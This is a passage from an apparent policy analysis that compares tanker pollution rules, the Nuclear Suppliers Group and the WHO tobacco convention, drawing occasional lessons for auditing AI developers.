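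Crude oil washing partly fits this criticism, because some owners would have installed it without a treaty. *Crude Oil Washing*, by Barker and Allsop, who worked for BP's shipping company, describes how very large tankers adopted it to reduce the time crews spent cleaning tanks with water. It also let owners keep cargo space once a 1978 conference accepted it as an alternative to segregated tanks on existing ships. Segregated tanks are much better evidence of the treaty's effect, because owners had to pay millions for something they did not want. Severe penalties also backed the rule, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a demanding agreement.

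The equipment rule differed from the discharge limits in all four ways that Mitchell lists, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. A rule that copied only the inspections, without the power to detain ships, might do much worse.

### Tankers outside the system

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many tankers have carried sanctioned oil without Western insurance or reliable inspection. *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), from FleetLeaks, a website that tracks these ships, gives an unattributed estimate that this "shadow fleet" has about 1,000 tankers, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tanker fleet. Estimates vary with which ships are counted. Tankers under sanctions carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

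Western governments have had some success against the registries that accept these ships. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, found that Barbados and Palau had removed all sanctioned shadow tankers, and that Panama had cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025. Many of the ships that lost their registration began to sail under false flags, claiming a nationality they did not have. This made them legally stateless, so European navies could board them. The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026) cites CREA figures showing that the number of falsely flagged shadow tankers then fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026.

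But many tankers moved to the Russian flag instead of returning to ordinary insurance and inspection, which makes it much harder for European navies to intercept them. CREA counted 107 such moves between January 2025 and June 2026, with only three in the last month. *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (FleetLeaks, 2026) cites Lloyd's List Intelligence data showing another 86 between the beginning of July and early October. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate rose from about six to nearly thirty.

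The *Caroline Bezengi* showed the risks of sailing without real insurance when it ran aground off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. FleetLeaks puts the cleanup cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and by September 2026 no insurer had offered to pay. An insurer that expects to pay for a spill has a reason to care about the ship's condition, but it seems that nobody with money had such a reason in this case.

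None of these figures measure illegal discharges, so they do not show that the equipment rule has failed. The *Caroline Bezengi* was built in 2001, when MARPOL required such ships to have both segregated tanks and crude oil washing. Equipment built into a ship usually stays there when the ship changes flag or loses insurance. Maintenance, honest surveys and money to cover accidents are easier to lose, because they depend on organisations continuing to do their job.

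The sanctions also demanded much more of private insurers and registries than MARPOL had. Under MARPOL, an owner who wanted insurance and access to ports could pay $5 million for the tanks and continue trading. Under the sanctions, the same insurers and registries were supposed to keep out a trade that finances a war, and a large state was willing to supply its own flag instead. Requiring private approval is very effective while companies have no good alternative to it, but less so when governments use it to deny them something worth more than the approval.

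The tanker case therefore supports a fairly narrow recommendation that the duty be put where a third party already has to approve the product before anyone can use it. Outside inspection alone is not enough, since inspectors in loading ports could also detect violations of the discharge limits. The requirement should be visible to an inspector in the product, and refusal of approval has to keep the product off the market. An outside auditor of an AI developer would meet that last condition only if the developer could not release a model without the auditor's approval.

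## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and nuclear exporters

A company that wants to export a nuclear reactor needs a licence from its government, so nuclear trade already has the kind of compulsory approval that worked for tankers. But a buyer refused by one country can go to a company in another. In the 1970s some exporters won orders by offering technology that other governments barred their own companies from selling, or by accepting looser inspections. Exporting governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975 to stop this. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from a research centre in Vienna, describes the group's guidelines as a common standard for countries "competing for global market share".

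### How the group works

The group has 48 member governments, which take every decision by consensus. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), it has no formal secretariat or general budget, and it never rules on an individual export. Each government rules on its own country's exports. In Britain, an export control unit assesses applications with non-proliferation officials from the energy department, as the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* explains. The United States divides the work among the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. An exporter therefore deals only with its own government, and a strict guideline has little effect if that government applies it loosely.

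The guidelines cover two lists of goods. The trigger list contains items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors, and exporting one triggers IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. The dual-use list contains goods with ordinary industrial uses, such as machine tools and lasers, that could also help a weapons programme. Hatz notes that some proposals for AI would control advanced chips similarly.

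The most sensitive items on the trigger list are enrichment and reprocessing plants, both of which can produce material for power stations or bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel.

Since 1992, every country except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states has had to accept "full-scope safeguards" to buy trigger-list items. This means IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, including plants it built itself. The buyer's government must also promise not to pass on sensitive items without the seller's consent.

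Members tell one another when they refuse a licence for dual-use goods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy, although another member can still approve the same sale if it first consults the government that refused.

Such warnings matter because a buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose each supplier has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to sell a country something dangerous. If three suppliers decide independently, all three refuse 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). With ten suppliers the figure falls to 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), so the buyer will usually find a seller even though every supplier is careful. These numbers are invented, but any control that depends on many separate governments has this problem. Sharing refusals helps because the suppliers' decisions are then no longer independent.

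### The sales behind the guidelines

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed what a buyer could achieve in an open market. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes how Indian officials negotiated with several countries at once and told each about the others' offers. In 1955 they obtained a British reactor design that was better than France's offer and gave India more control. They then bought a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, and refused international inspection of their imports. The plutonium for the test came from the Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant that used American technology. An American company, Vitro International, had helped design the plant, apparently without needing an export licence.

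A year after the test, West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight nuclear power stations and the technology for the whole fuel cycle. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts the value at about DM 12 billion, the largest single export in German history. American companies could also build reactors, and Westinghouse had the contract for Brazil's first, but Washington would not let them sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. West German officials told American diplomats that Brazil would not buy the reactors without that technology, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. The Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany* explains that Brazil had also come to see the United States as an unreliable source of fuel. The enrichment and reprocessing technology was therefore a large part of why KWU,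 the Siemens subsidiary that made the reactors, won the order.

The German government pointed out that Brazil had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But Brazil was outside the NPT, and the agreement did not open all of the country's nuclear programme to inspectors. In a speech that Gall (1976) quotes, the American senator Abraham Ribicoff blamed "cutthroat nuclear competition" for the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants.

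Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common terms for nuclear exports. France had not joined the NPT, and if the agreement had excluded it, France would presumably have gained the business that others turned down. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the others accepted a "lowest common denominator" to keep France in. The guidelines required safeguards on the exported items and restraint in selling sensitive plants, but not full-scope safeguards. The governments left existing sales agreements, Germany's with Brazil and France's with Pakistan, to bilateral talks. They adopted the guidelines in 1976 and published them in 1978. The group then stopped meeting until 1991 because its members disagreed.

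| Buyer and seller | Main sensitive item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, from West Germany (1975) | Enrichment and reprocessing | The sale went ahead, but the joint enrichment company later closed |
| South Korea, from France | Reprocessing plant | South Korea began to give way in January 1976 |
| Pakistan, from France | Reprocessing plant | France withdrew in 1978 |
| Iran, from West Germany (1976) | Agreement much like Brazil's | German work stopped after the 1979 revolution |
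| Romania, from France (1978) | Shielded cells for extracting plutonium | Romania extracted plutonium in 1985 |

American pressure worked best on South Korea. Washington threatened to withhold loans for reactors it had already sold there and to end all nuclear trade with the country, and Canada threatened to cancel its own reactor sale. France agreed to withdraw only if it was compensated. Unlike Brazil, South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, concludes that the Ford and Carter administrations had only partial success with French and German exports overall.

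The Brazilian sale disappointed both sides. URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, refused to provide its centrifuges, so Brazil adopted an experimental German method that forces uranium gas through jet nozzles. This method used far more electricity than the centrifuges the Brazilian navy later developed by itself, and the joint enrichment company dissolved partly for that reason, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. Only one of the eight planned reactors, Angra 2, has entered service. The treaty was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary, DW reported. Refusing Brazil the best technology probably delayed it by years but did not prevent it from learning to enrich uranium.

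Romania's purchase is the most awkward case for the early guidelines. Two years after both companies' governments had adopted them, Romania negotiated with the American company General Atomics and then bought from a French firm, Ateliers et Chantiers de Bretagne, which offered a much better price and less intrusive inspections. The Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* describes West Germany's agreement with Iran, which also came several months after the guidelines were adopted.

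### Iraq's suppliers and the Khan network

The first guidelines covered complete plants and specialised equipment. Iraq, which had joined the NPT, got round them by buying ordinary industrial goods that were not on the trigger list and using them to make listed items. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Many of Iraq's suppliers were European. The German company H+H Metalform sold Iraq machines for shaping metal into the thin-walled cylinders that centrifuges need. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer who had worked on centrifuges, sold Iraq secret designs and was later convicted of treason. Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker under Iraqi ownership, exported machine tools that could make weapons parts. Prosecutors charged three of its managers with deceiving the licensing authorities, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister,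 Alan Clark, admitted that the government had known about the likely military use. The government had enough information to refuse the export licences but preferred to allow the sale.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round the controls differently. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His programme then bought parts from European companies one at a time. This let Pakistan make bomb material by enriching uranium even after France cancelled the reprocessing plant. Khan's associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

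For Libya, Khan's network replaced established suppliers with workshops that had little nuclear experience. Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts for a customer in Dubai, and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the NSG. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya and found the parts on board. Khan confessed on television a few months later. Pakistan's government blamed him and his associates, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this account because the government itself had shown interest in exporting centrifuges.

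Unlike a reactor builder, a workshop that makes a single aluminium part might honestly claim not to know what the part is for. When production is spread across many small suppliers, an official has to judge each shipment without seeing the machine the parts will form, and the middleman may be the only person who knows the whole order.

### Repairing the controls

In 1992 the NSG adopted the dual-use list, the system for sharing refusals and the requirement for full-scope safeguards. In 2004, after Khan's network became public, it added a "catch-all" rule that governments should be able to stop the export of an item on neither of its lists if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it in a weapons programme. The rule matters because no list can include every useful pump or valve. It also makes the exporter's knowledge important, since a sales engineer who has discussed the order with the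 customer often knows more about its purpose than the licensing office.

Germany changed its law after scandals over exports to Iraq and over a chemical weapons plant in Libya. It raised the penalties, enlarged the licensing authority and required exporters of controlled goods to name a member of their top management who is personally responsible for compliance. The last change costs little, and it means that a company that blames a violation on a junior salesman must also explain what the responsible director was doing.

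Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, went further than the law required. Its products had reached the Pakistani and Iraqi nuclear programmes, and some of its former employees had become important suppliers to Khan. In the early 1990s its management adopted a charter that put non-proliferation ahead of commercial interest. The company began screening customers more strictly and reporting suspicious enquiries to the authorities. Such reports are valuable because a buyer who is turned away usually tries another supplier.

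It is hard to say how much difference the charter made. Leybold adopted it when German law was changing, newspapers were writing about Iraq's suppliers, and the company had good reason to fear prosecution. Sales to weapons programmes were presumably a small part of its business, so giving them up cost much less than the bad publicity. This resembles DuPont's position with CFCs, except that Leybold did not need a new product to replace the lost sales. A company that depended on such customers would be less likely to give them up.

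The NSG now tries to involve companies directly. It held workshops with industry representatives in 2019 and 2024, and in 2025 it finished revising its advice on companies' internal compliance programmes.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

The 1992 rule should have kept India out of the market, because India had nuclear weapons, had not joined the NPT and would not open its military plants to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they wanted civil nuclear trade anyway. In September 2008 the NSG, which had been founded in response to India's nuclear test, made its largest exception for India. The group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list items for use in civilian plants under IAEA inspection. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export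 controls into line with the group's.

Business groups strongly supported the change. The US-India Business Council lobbied Congress for the agreement, and its supporters spoke of contracts worth $100 billion or more. But the Bush administration also wanted India as a partner against a stronger China, so it had reason to pursue the agreement even without the reactor companies. The lobbying probably helped more in Congress than in the NSG, where Washington had to persuade several reluctant governments.

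American reactor makers gained little from the exemption. More than fifteen years later, none of them had started building a reactor in India. In 2010 India passed a liability law that let plant operators claim damages from their suppliers after an accident, a risk American companies were unwilling to accept. Russia's state company could accept terms that private firms would not, and Russia expanded the power station it was already building at Kudankulam. India also gained access to foreign uranium, which it badly needed. An industry's forecasts of its earnings from looser rules deserve as much caution as its forecasts of the costs of stricter ones.

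China has sold reactors to Pakistan without obtaining an exemption from the group, although Pakistan, like India, is outside the NPT and does not have full-scope safeguards. China joined the group in 2004 and said that an earlier agreement covered further reactors at Chashma. It later supplied two larger reactors near Karachi. Gheorghe argues that these sales undermine one of the group's main rules. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, so the direct danger is limited and the damage is mostly to the rule. The group has no penalty to impose on China, which can block any collective decision.

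The consensus rule has also kept the membership unchanged. The group has considered admitting India since 2011. The United States and Russia support India's admission, but China objects and favours Pakistan. The group had 48 members in May 2026, the same number as a year earlier.

### The exporters' own code

The main reactor exporters published their *Principles of Conduct* in September 2011, after three years of talks organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The code covers safety, physical security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics. Companies from North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea adopted it, but Chinese reactor makers, which were about to become serious competitors, did not.

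The code's non-proliferation provisions mostly repeat what the exporters' governments already required. It could have more effect on safety and liability, where a new customer country may have weak laws. But it has no penalties, and no outside body checks whether the exporters follow it, whereas reactor operators review one another's plants. A company that lost an order to a competitor with lower standards would have no remedy under the code. The code is therefore fairly weak evidence that exporters can restrain competition among themselves, though it may give companies a useful common reason to refuse a customer's request.

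### Commercial competition or security interests?

Gheorghe's explanation for the spread of nuclear weapons starts with the nuclear market. A seller that insists on strict conditions risks losing the order, so more suppliers mean better terms for the buyer. Great powers try to prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel, and the NSG is her main example. These efforts succeed when there are few great powers and their rivalry is mild. In her view, control works best under one dominant power and worst under several hostile ones.

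Her evidence covers the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when competition was open, or about one every four years. Two more acquired them from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight years, and only North Korea did between 1991 and 2014. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975. The pattern fits her theory, but ten countries are too few to distinguish her theory from other explanations.

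Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two explanations for the decline of the old nuclear export market. First, the NPT, regional nuclear-free zones and a 2004 UN resolution obliging all states to control exports made weapons programmes harder over the same period. Second, suppliers learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s, but after India's test, it and other suppliers learned what they should not sell. If Early is right, renewed rivalry need not bring back the old market, because governments will remember what they learned.

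Another objection is that security interests, more than sales, decide who gets help. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) emphasises the supplier's strategic position. A state has less to fear from a new nuclear power if the weapons mainly threaten its rivals, so it may help a buyer for reasons that have little to do with profit. China's assistance to Pakistan, the enemy of its rival India, fits this well. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* finds that US efforts in the 1970s had mixed results partly because other American interests competed with non-proliferation.

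Gheorghe's theory can explain some of this, since it already holds that whether a cartel forms depends on rivalry among the great powers. The two sides disagree mainly about the suppliers' motives. Germany's sale to Brazil and France's sale to Romania look commercial, but strategy seems at least as important in India's exemption and China's sales to Pakistan. Companies nearly always have a reason to ask for looser terms, but whether they get them depends largely on what else their government wants from the buyer.

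Her method also leaves out much of what companies did. She counts exporting countries instead of firms, because firms need government approval, and sales of whole facilities instead of parts, so her figures largely omit Iraq's machine tools and Khan's centrifuge components. In the publisher's description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, Iraq ran into "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". That may be true of complete plants, but European companies sold Iraq a great deal of equipment before 1991, and a war stopped the programme.

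Early suggests waiting 10 to 20 years to see whether sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology rise as the great powers become more hostile. Saudi Arabia could provide a test sooner. Gheorghe wrote in 2019 that it was seeking enrichment technology by playing suppliers off against one another, much as India had done in the 1950s. She expected the United States and Russia to be tempted to relax their terms, because Saudi Arabia could turn to China if they insisted on strict conditions.

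## The tobacco control convention and cigarette makers

Tobacco control succeeds only if cigarette makers sell fewer cigarettes, so they could not satisfy health ministries without losing sales. DuPont, by contrast, could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, and a tanker owner could install the required tanks and carry as much oil as before. British American Tobacco earned nearly all its revenue from tobacco when governments were negotiating the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, so its stake ratio was close to 100 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for DuPont.

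### What the convention requires

Governments adopted the convention in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. By 2019 all but 13 members of the United Nations had joined (Hoffman, Poirier et al., 2019, *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*). Its parties promise to tax tobacco, keep indoor public places free of smoke, put health warnings on packs, end tobacco advertising and help smokers quit. Each party has three years to introduce the warnings and five to ban advertising. The duty on taxes is much vaguer and leaves the rate to each government. The convention has no penalty for a party that does nothing.

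The convention's most unusual provision is Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. The ozone treaty, by contrast, put industry experts on its technical panels. Those experts could help replace CFCs, but a cigarette company has little reason to help a ministry reduce smoking. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that nine countries had written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws by 2025. Others rely on codes of conduct or circulars. In many countries these policies also cover members of parliament, but they can be hard to apply because elected officials have separate rules.

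### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

The policies themselves seem to work. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) covers 126 countries and counts how many of five convention measures each had introduced at the highest level on the WHO's scale. For taxes, that level means at least 75 per cent of the retail price. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of countries at the highest level rose from 3 to 28 for taxes and from 4 to 16 for advertising bans. But in 2014, 51 countries had none of the five measures at that level, and only one had all five.

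Each additional measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points in the smoking rate, or 0.94 points after adjusting for region, income and membership of the convention. The average country added about 0.8 measures, and its smoking rate fell by 2.55 points between 2005 and 2015. The new measures account for about half of that fall on the unadjusted estimate (0.8 × 1.57 ≈ 1.25 points) and less than a third on the adjusted one. The study found only an association, and governments that raise tobacco taxes may have populations that were already turning against smoking.

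A country can adopt tobacco control policies without joining any treaty, so the convention can be credited only with policies that governments would otherwise have adopted later or never. In *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, Hiilamo and Glantz (2021) found that countries that had ratified the convention earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings, which suggests that membership helped.

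Hoffman and colleagues asked whether the treaty changed how much people smoke. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a certain date and checks whether later figures depart from it. If the average adult's yearly consumption fell by 20 cigarettes a year both before and after 2003, the method would find no effect of the treaty, even though consumption kept falling.

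Their data covered 71 countries from 1970 to 2015 and more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. They found no significant change in the global trend after 2003. The result was the same when they tested for a change from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the treaty became binding in each country. They also found no global effect using a second model, which forecast consumption from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. By 2013, however, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than this model predicted, and adults in poorer countries over 500 more.

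Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. They did not test this, and rising incomes could also explain why people in poorer countries smoked more. Their model could also have missed a fairly large global effect, because in 2008 actual consumption would have had to differ from the forecast by 364 cigarettes per adult for the difference to be significant at the 95 per cent level.

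In a reply titled *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) accepted the main conclusions and called for more "harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. They worked for a foundation that had received $80 million from Philip Morris International in both 2018 and 2019, although the foundation's bylaws barred the company from influencing its work. Some of their points hold regardless of who paid them, such as that large pictorial warnings do little in India, where shops sell cigarettes singly. A commentary from IPS News instead called for poorer countries to carry out the existing convention more fully.

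A newer study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), contradicts Hoffman and colleagues. It covers people under 25, who respond more to prices and new rules. The researchers estimate that ten years after ratification, 170 countries had 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be very small. The declines were about twice as steep in the 23 countries that had also raised tobacco taxes substantially.

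| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Countries | 71 | 170, without China |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Ten years before ratification |
| Data | Production, trade and sales | Surveys, with a model filling the gaps |
| Worldwide | No significant change | 7.5% less smoking among under-25s |
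| Rich countries | Faster decline | Slower decline |
| Poorer countries | More smoking than forecast | Faster decline, especially in the poorest |

Paraje and colleagues object that the earlier study, by Hoffman's team, started from 2003, when only five countries had ratified, and that trends from the 1970s are a poor guide to smoking decades later. The first objection is only partly fair, since Hoffman's team also tried each country's own date. The second seems stronger. But the newer study fills gaps between surveys with a model, which can smooth away the sudden breaks that the method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar results for the 65 countries with the most surveys.

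The two studies' disagreement about rich and poor countries is harder to explain. Young people may have given up smoking while older smokers bought more, but the poorest countries tend to have the fewest surveys. Neither study has a proper control group, since nearly every country joined. The convention probably helped some governments to act sooner, but its effect on world smoking is uncertain and could be close to zero.

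### Lobbying governments and delegations

Governments reporting on the convention name industry interference as their main difficulty, according to the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025). The index scores 100 countries on how well they resist this interference. Of the 90 countries also in the previous edition, 46 did worse and 34 did better. Civil-society groups that favour tobacco control assign the scores from public information, so the rankings are one side's judgement, though some of the individual cases are well documented.

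In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed postponing plain cigarette packs from 2020 to 2023. The country's anti-corruption commission later released documents showing that the members had copied lobbyists' text into the bill's explanatory notes. In Brazil, a senator who introduced a bill to legalise e-cigarettes admitted that the industry had helped draft it. A few months earlier, the senator had visited a Philip Morris factory in Italy on a sponsored trip. Tanzania has been trying to pass a new tobacco law since 2017, and Zambia has not yet put its 2018 draft before parliament. Papua New Guinea passed a law in 2016 but never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. Assunta attributes much of this delay to the industry, but ministries are often slow in other fields too.

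Lobbying sometimes fails. Allies of the industry in Ghana tried to persuade individual members of parliament to reject a higher tobacco tax, but parliament passed it in May 2023.

Companies also try to influence the convention's own meetings. About 160 parties met in Geneva in November 2025. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) reports that they failed to agree on a ban on plastic cigarette filters or on rules for disclosing what tobacco products contain. They called for stronger laws on the industry's liability and on pollution, but those decisions are not binding. According to ASH's *COP11 Synopsis* (2025), another decision only invited governments to consider a list of "forward-looking" measures.

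Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation, blamed the composition of the delegations, which he called "a bit out of control". Article 5.3 does not let the convention's secretariat choose whom a government sends. Since the parties try to decide by consensus, as the nuclear suppliers do, a company may need only a few sympathetic delegations to postpone a decision.

### Lawsuits that failed and still caused delay

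In 2010 Philip Morris companies brought an arbitration claim against Uruguay under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required warnings on 80 per cent of each pack and allowed only one variety of each brand, because smokers might believe that "gold" or "blue" versions were safer. The companies argued that these rules had damaged their trademarks and asked for about $22 million. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected the claims and ordered the companies to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. Uruguay had spent about $10 million on its defence and had needed help from an American charity, Bloomberg Philanthropies, to pay for it.

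Australia faced legal challenges after it announced in 2010 that it would require cigarettes to be sold in plain packs, without logos or brand colours. Cigarette makers lost in the country's High Court in 2012. Philip Morris had also put its Australian business under a Hong Kong affiliate, which sued under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the arbitrators dismissed that claim without deciding whether the packaging requirement broke the treaty, because the company had restructured to bring the case when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia recovered only about half of its legal costs in the arbitration.

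The third challenge was at the World Trade Organization, where only governments can bring cases. Ukraine complained in 2012, followed by Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia. Tobacco companies helped some of them pay their legal costs. The complainants said that plain packs violated trademark rights and restricted trade more than necessary. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the final appeal failed in June 2020.

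The companies lost all of these cases, but a lawsuit can be profitable even if it has no chance of success. As a hypothetical example, suppose a packaging rule would cost a company $50 million a year in profit once several other countries copied it. If a $20 million lawsuit delays those countries by a year, the company gains $30 million. Such a delay occurred in New Zealand, which announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packs, held back because of the legal challenges to Australia's law, and required the packs only from 2018. Poorer countries have more reason to hesitate, since a legal bill of $10 million can exceed what a health ministry spends on tobacco control.

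Such suits become less useful once a government has won. Uruguay and Australia kept their rules, and later governments could copy them with much less legal risk. Litigation therefore seems most useful for stopping the second or third country from adopting a new measure.

### Smuggling and Codentify

In the 1990s large tobacco companies sold huge quantities of cigarettes to dealers who smuggled them into countries with high taxes. A manufacturer receives its price whether or not the smoker pays tax, and cheaper cigarettes increase sales. Smuggling also gave companies an argument against higher taxes. Canadian manufacturers exported cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers brought them back. The Canadian government cut tobacco taxes in 1994 to make this less profitable. In 2008 two of the manufacturers pleaded guilty to offences connected with the trade, and their fines and settlements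 came to more than C$1 billion.

The European Community sued Philip Morris and other companies in American courts in 2000. Philip Morris International settled in 2004 without admitting wrongdoing and promised $1.25 billion over twelve years. Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco later agreed to pay about $900 million between them. The companies also promised to control whom they supplied and to make extra payments if the authorities seized large amounts of their genuine cigarettes. The extra payments gave them a financial reason to watch their dealers, but also a reason to classify seized cigarettes as counterfeit. The European Union let the Philip Morris agreement expire in 2016.

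In 2012 the parties to the convention adopted a separate protocol on illicit trade, which took effect in 2018. It requires governments to license manufacturers and to set up a system that tracks each pack from the factory through the supply chain. It also forbids governments to delegate their tracking duties to the industry, a rule directly relevant to Codentify, the companies' own tracking system. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* describes industry activity around the protocol's fourth meeting, in November 2025.

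Philip Morris developed a system called Codentify and licensed it to its three main competitors for free. Machines on the production line printed a unique code on each pack, which an official could check later. The companies said the system was cheap, already worked and met the protocol's requirements. Critics replied that the companies generated the codes themselves. If a factory ran an extra shift and printed no codes, or printed the same codes twice, the manufacturer's database might not reveal it. In 2016 the companies transferred the system to another firm, Inexto, but critics doubted its independence because some of its staff had come from Philip Morris.

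CFC makers also measured their own output, but the US government could compare the reports of a few factories with their sales and raw materials. Cigarettes are easier to hide, and their makers had a record of supplying smugglers. Under the EU's tracking system, which began in 2019, independent bodies issue the codes, but manufacturers still print them and pay for the databases, so the system is not fully independent of the industry. Similarly, if an AI developer kept the only logs of its training runs, an auditor could verify the recorded runs but might never learn of the others.

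Assunta counts at least 20 governments that still work with tobacco companies through agreements, training or joint action against smuggling. Seventeen of them have not joined the protocol. A customs service with little money may welcome free equipment and information from a manufacturer, even if the manufacturer has an interest in what the service finds.

### When the government owns the producer

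China National Tobacco Corporation makes more than 40 per cent of the world's cigarettes and sells nearly all of them at home. According to York University's *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019), China consumed over 2.5 million tonnes of cigarettes in 2013, more than the next 40 countries combined. The corporation shares its leadership with its regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which has also taken part in the group of ministries responsible for carrying out the convention.

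The guidelines on Article 5.3 tell governments to treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. This is difficult when the company's managers are also the regulators and its profits help fund the government. China tied with the Philippines for the worst score, 20 points, in the part of the interference index that measures the industry's role in making policy.

China raised its tobacco tax in 2009, but the state-owned monopoly kept retail prices almost unchanged, so smokers had little reason to buy less. When the government raised the tax again in 2015, it also raised wholesale prices, and sales fell. A state that owns the producer can prevent a tax from reducing sales or make it do so very quickly.

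The share of Chinese people under 25 who smoke rose from 10.7 per cent in the year of ratification to 13.1 per cent ten years later, according to Paraje and colleagues. In the other 170 countries it fell from 12.5 to 11.2 per cent. The difference fits the view that a state producer weakens tobacco control, but China's incomes also grew unusually fast in those years.

Private tobacco companies can be just as influential as state-owned ones. China scored 73 overall on the interference index, where higher scores mean more interference, while the Dominican Republic scored 98, Switzerland 96 and the United States 94. None of the latter three has joined the convention. State ownership mainly makes the conflict of interest harder to remove, because a minister can stop meeting lobbyists more easily than give up revenue from the state's own company.

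### Are heated tobacco and vaping a substitute?

Heated tobacco products warm tobacco without burning it, and e-cigarettes vaporise a liquid that usually contains nicotine. Large cigarette companies make both and can sell them at a profit, just as CFC producers could with CFC substitutes. Philip Morris International now gets around two-fifths of its revenue from smoke-free products, and British American Tobacco gets a little under a fifth. The stake ratio for cigarettes has therefore fallen well below 100 per cent, at least for Philip Morris International.

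The resemblance to DuPont is limited. DuPont needed a global rule to find buyers for its substitutes, but smokers may switch to the new products even if cigarettes aren't restricted, and companies can sell both, sometimes to the same person. The new products also sustain the addiction that many governments want to end, and health groups accuse the industry of using flavours and bright colours to attract teenagers.

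Many governments have therefore rejected these substitutes. At least 46 countries ban both e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, according to Assunta and Dela Rosa. Supporters of harm reduction object that smokers in those countries can still buy cigarettes, the most dangerous product, but not a safer one. This objection is serious where adults would switch to the new products, but weaker where the products mostly attract people who would never have smoked.

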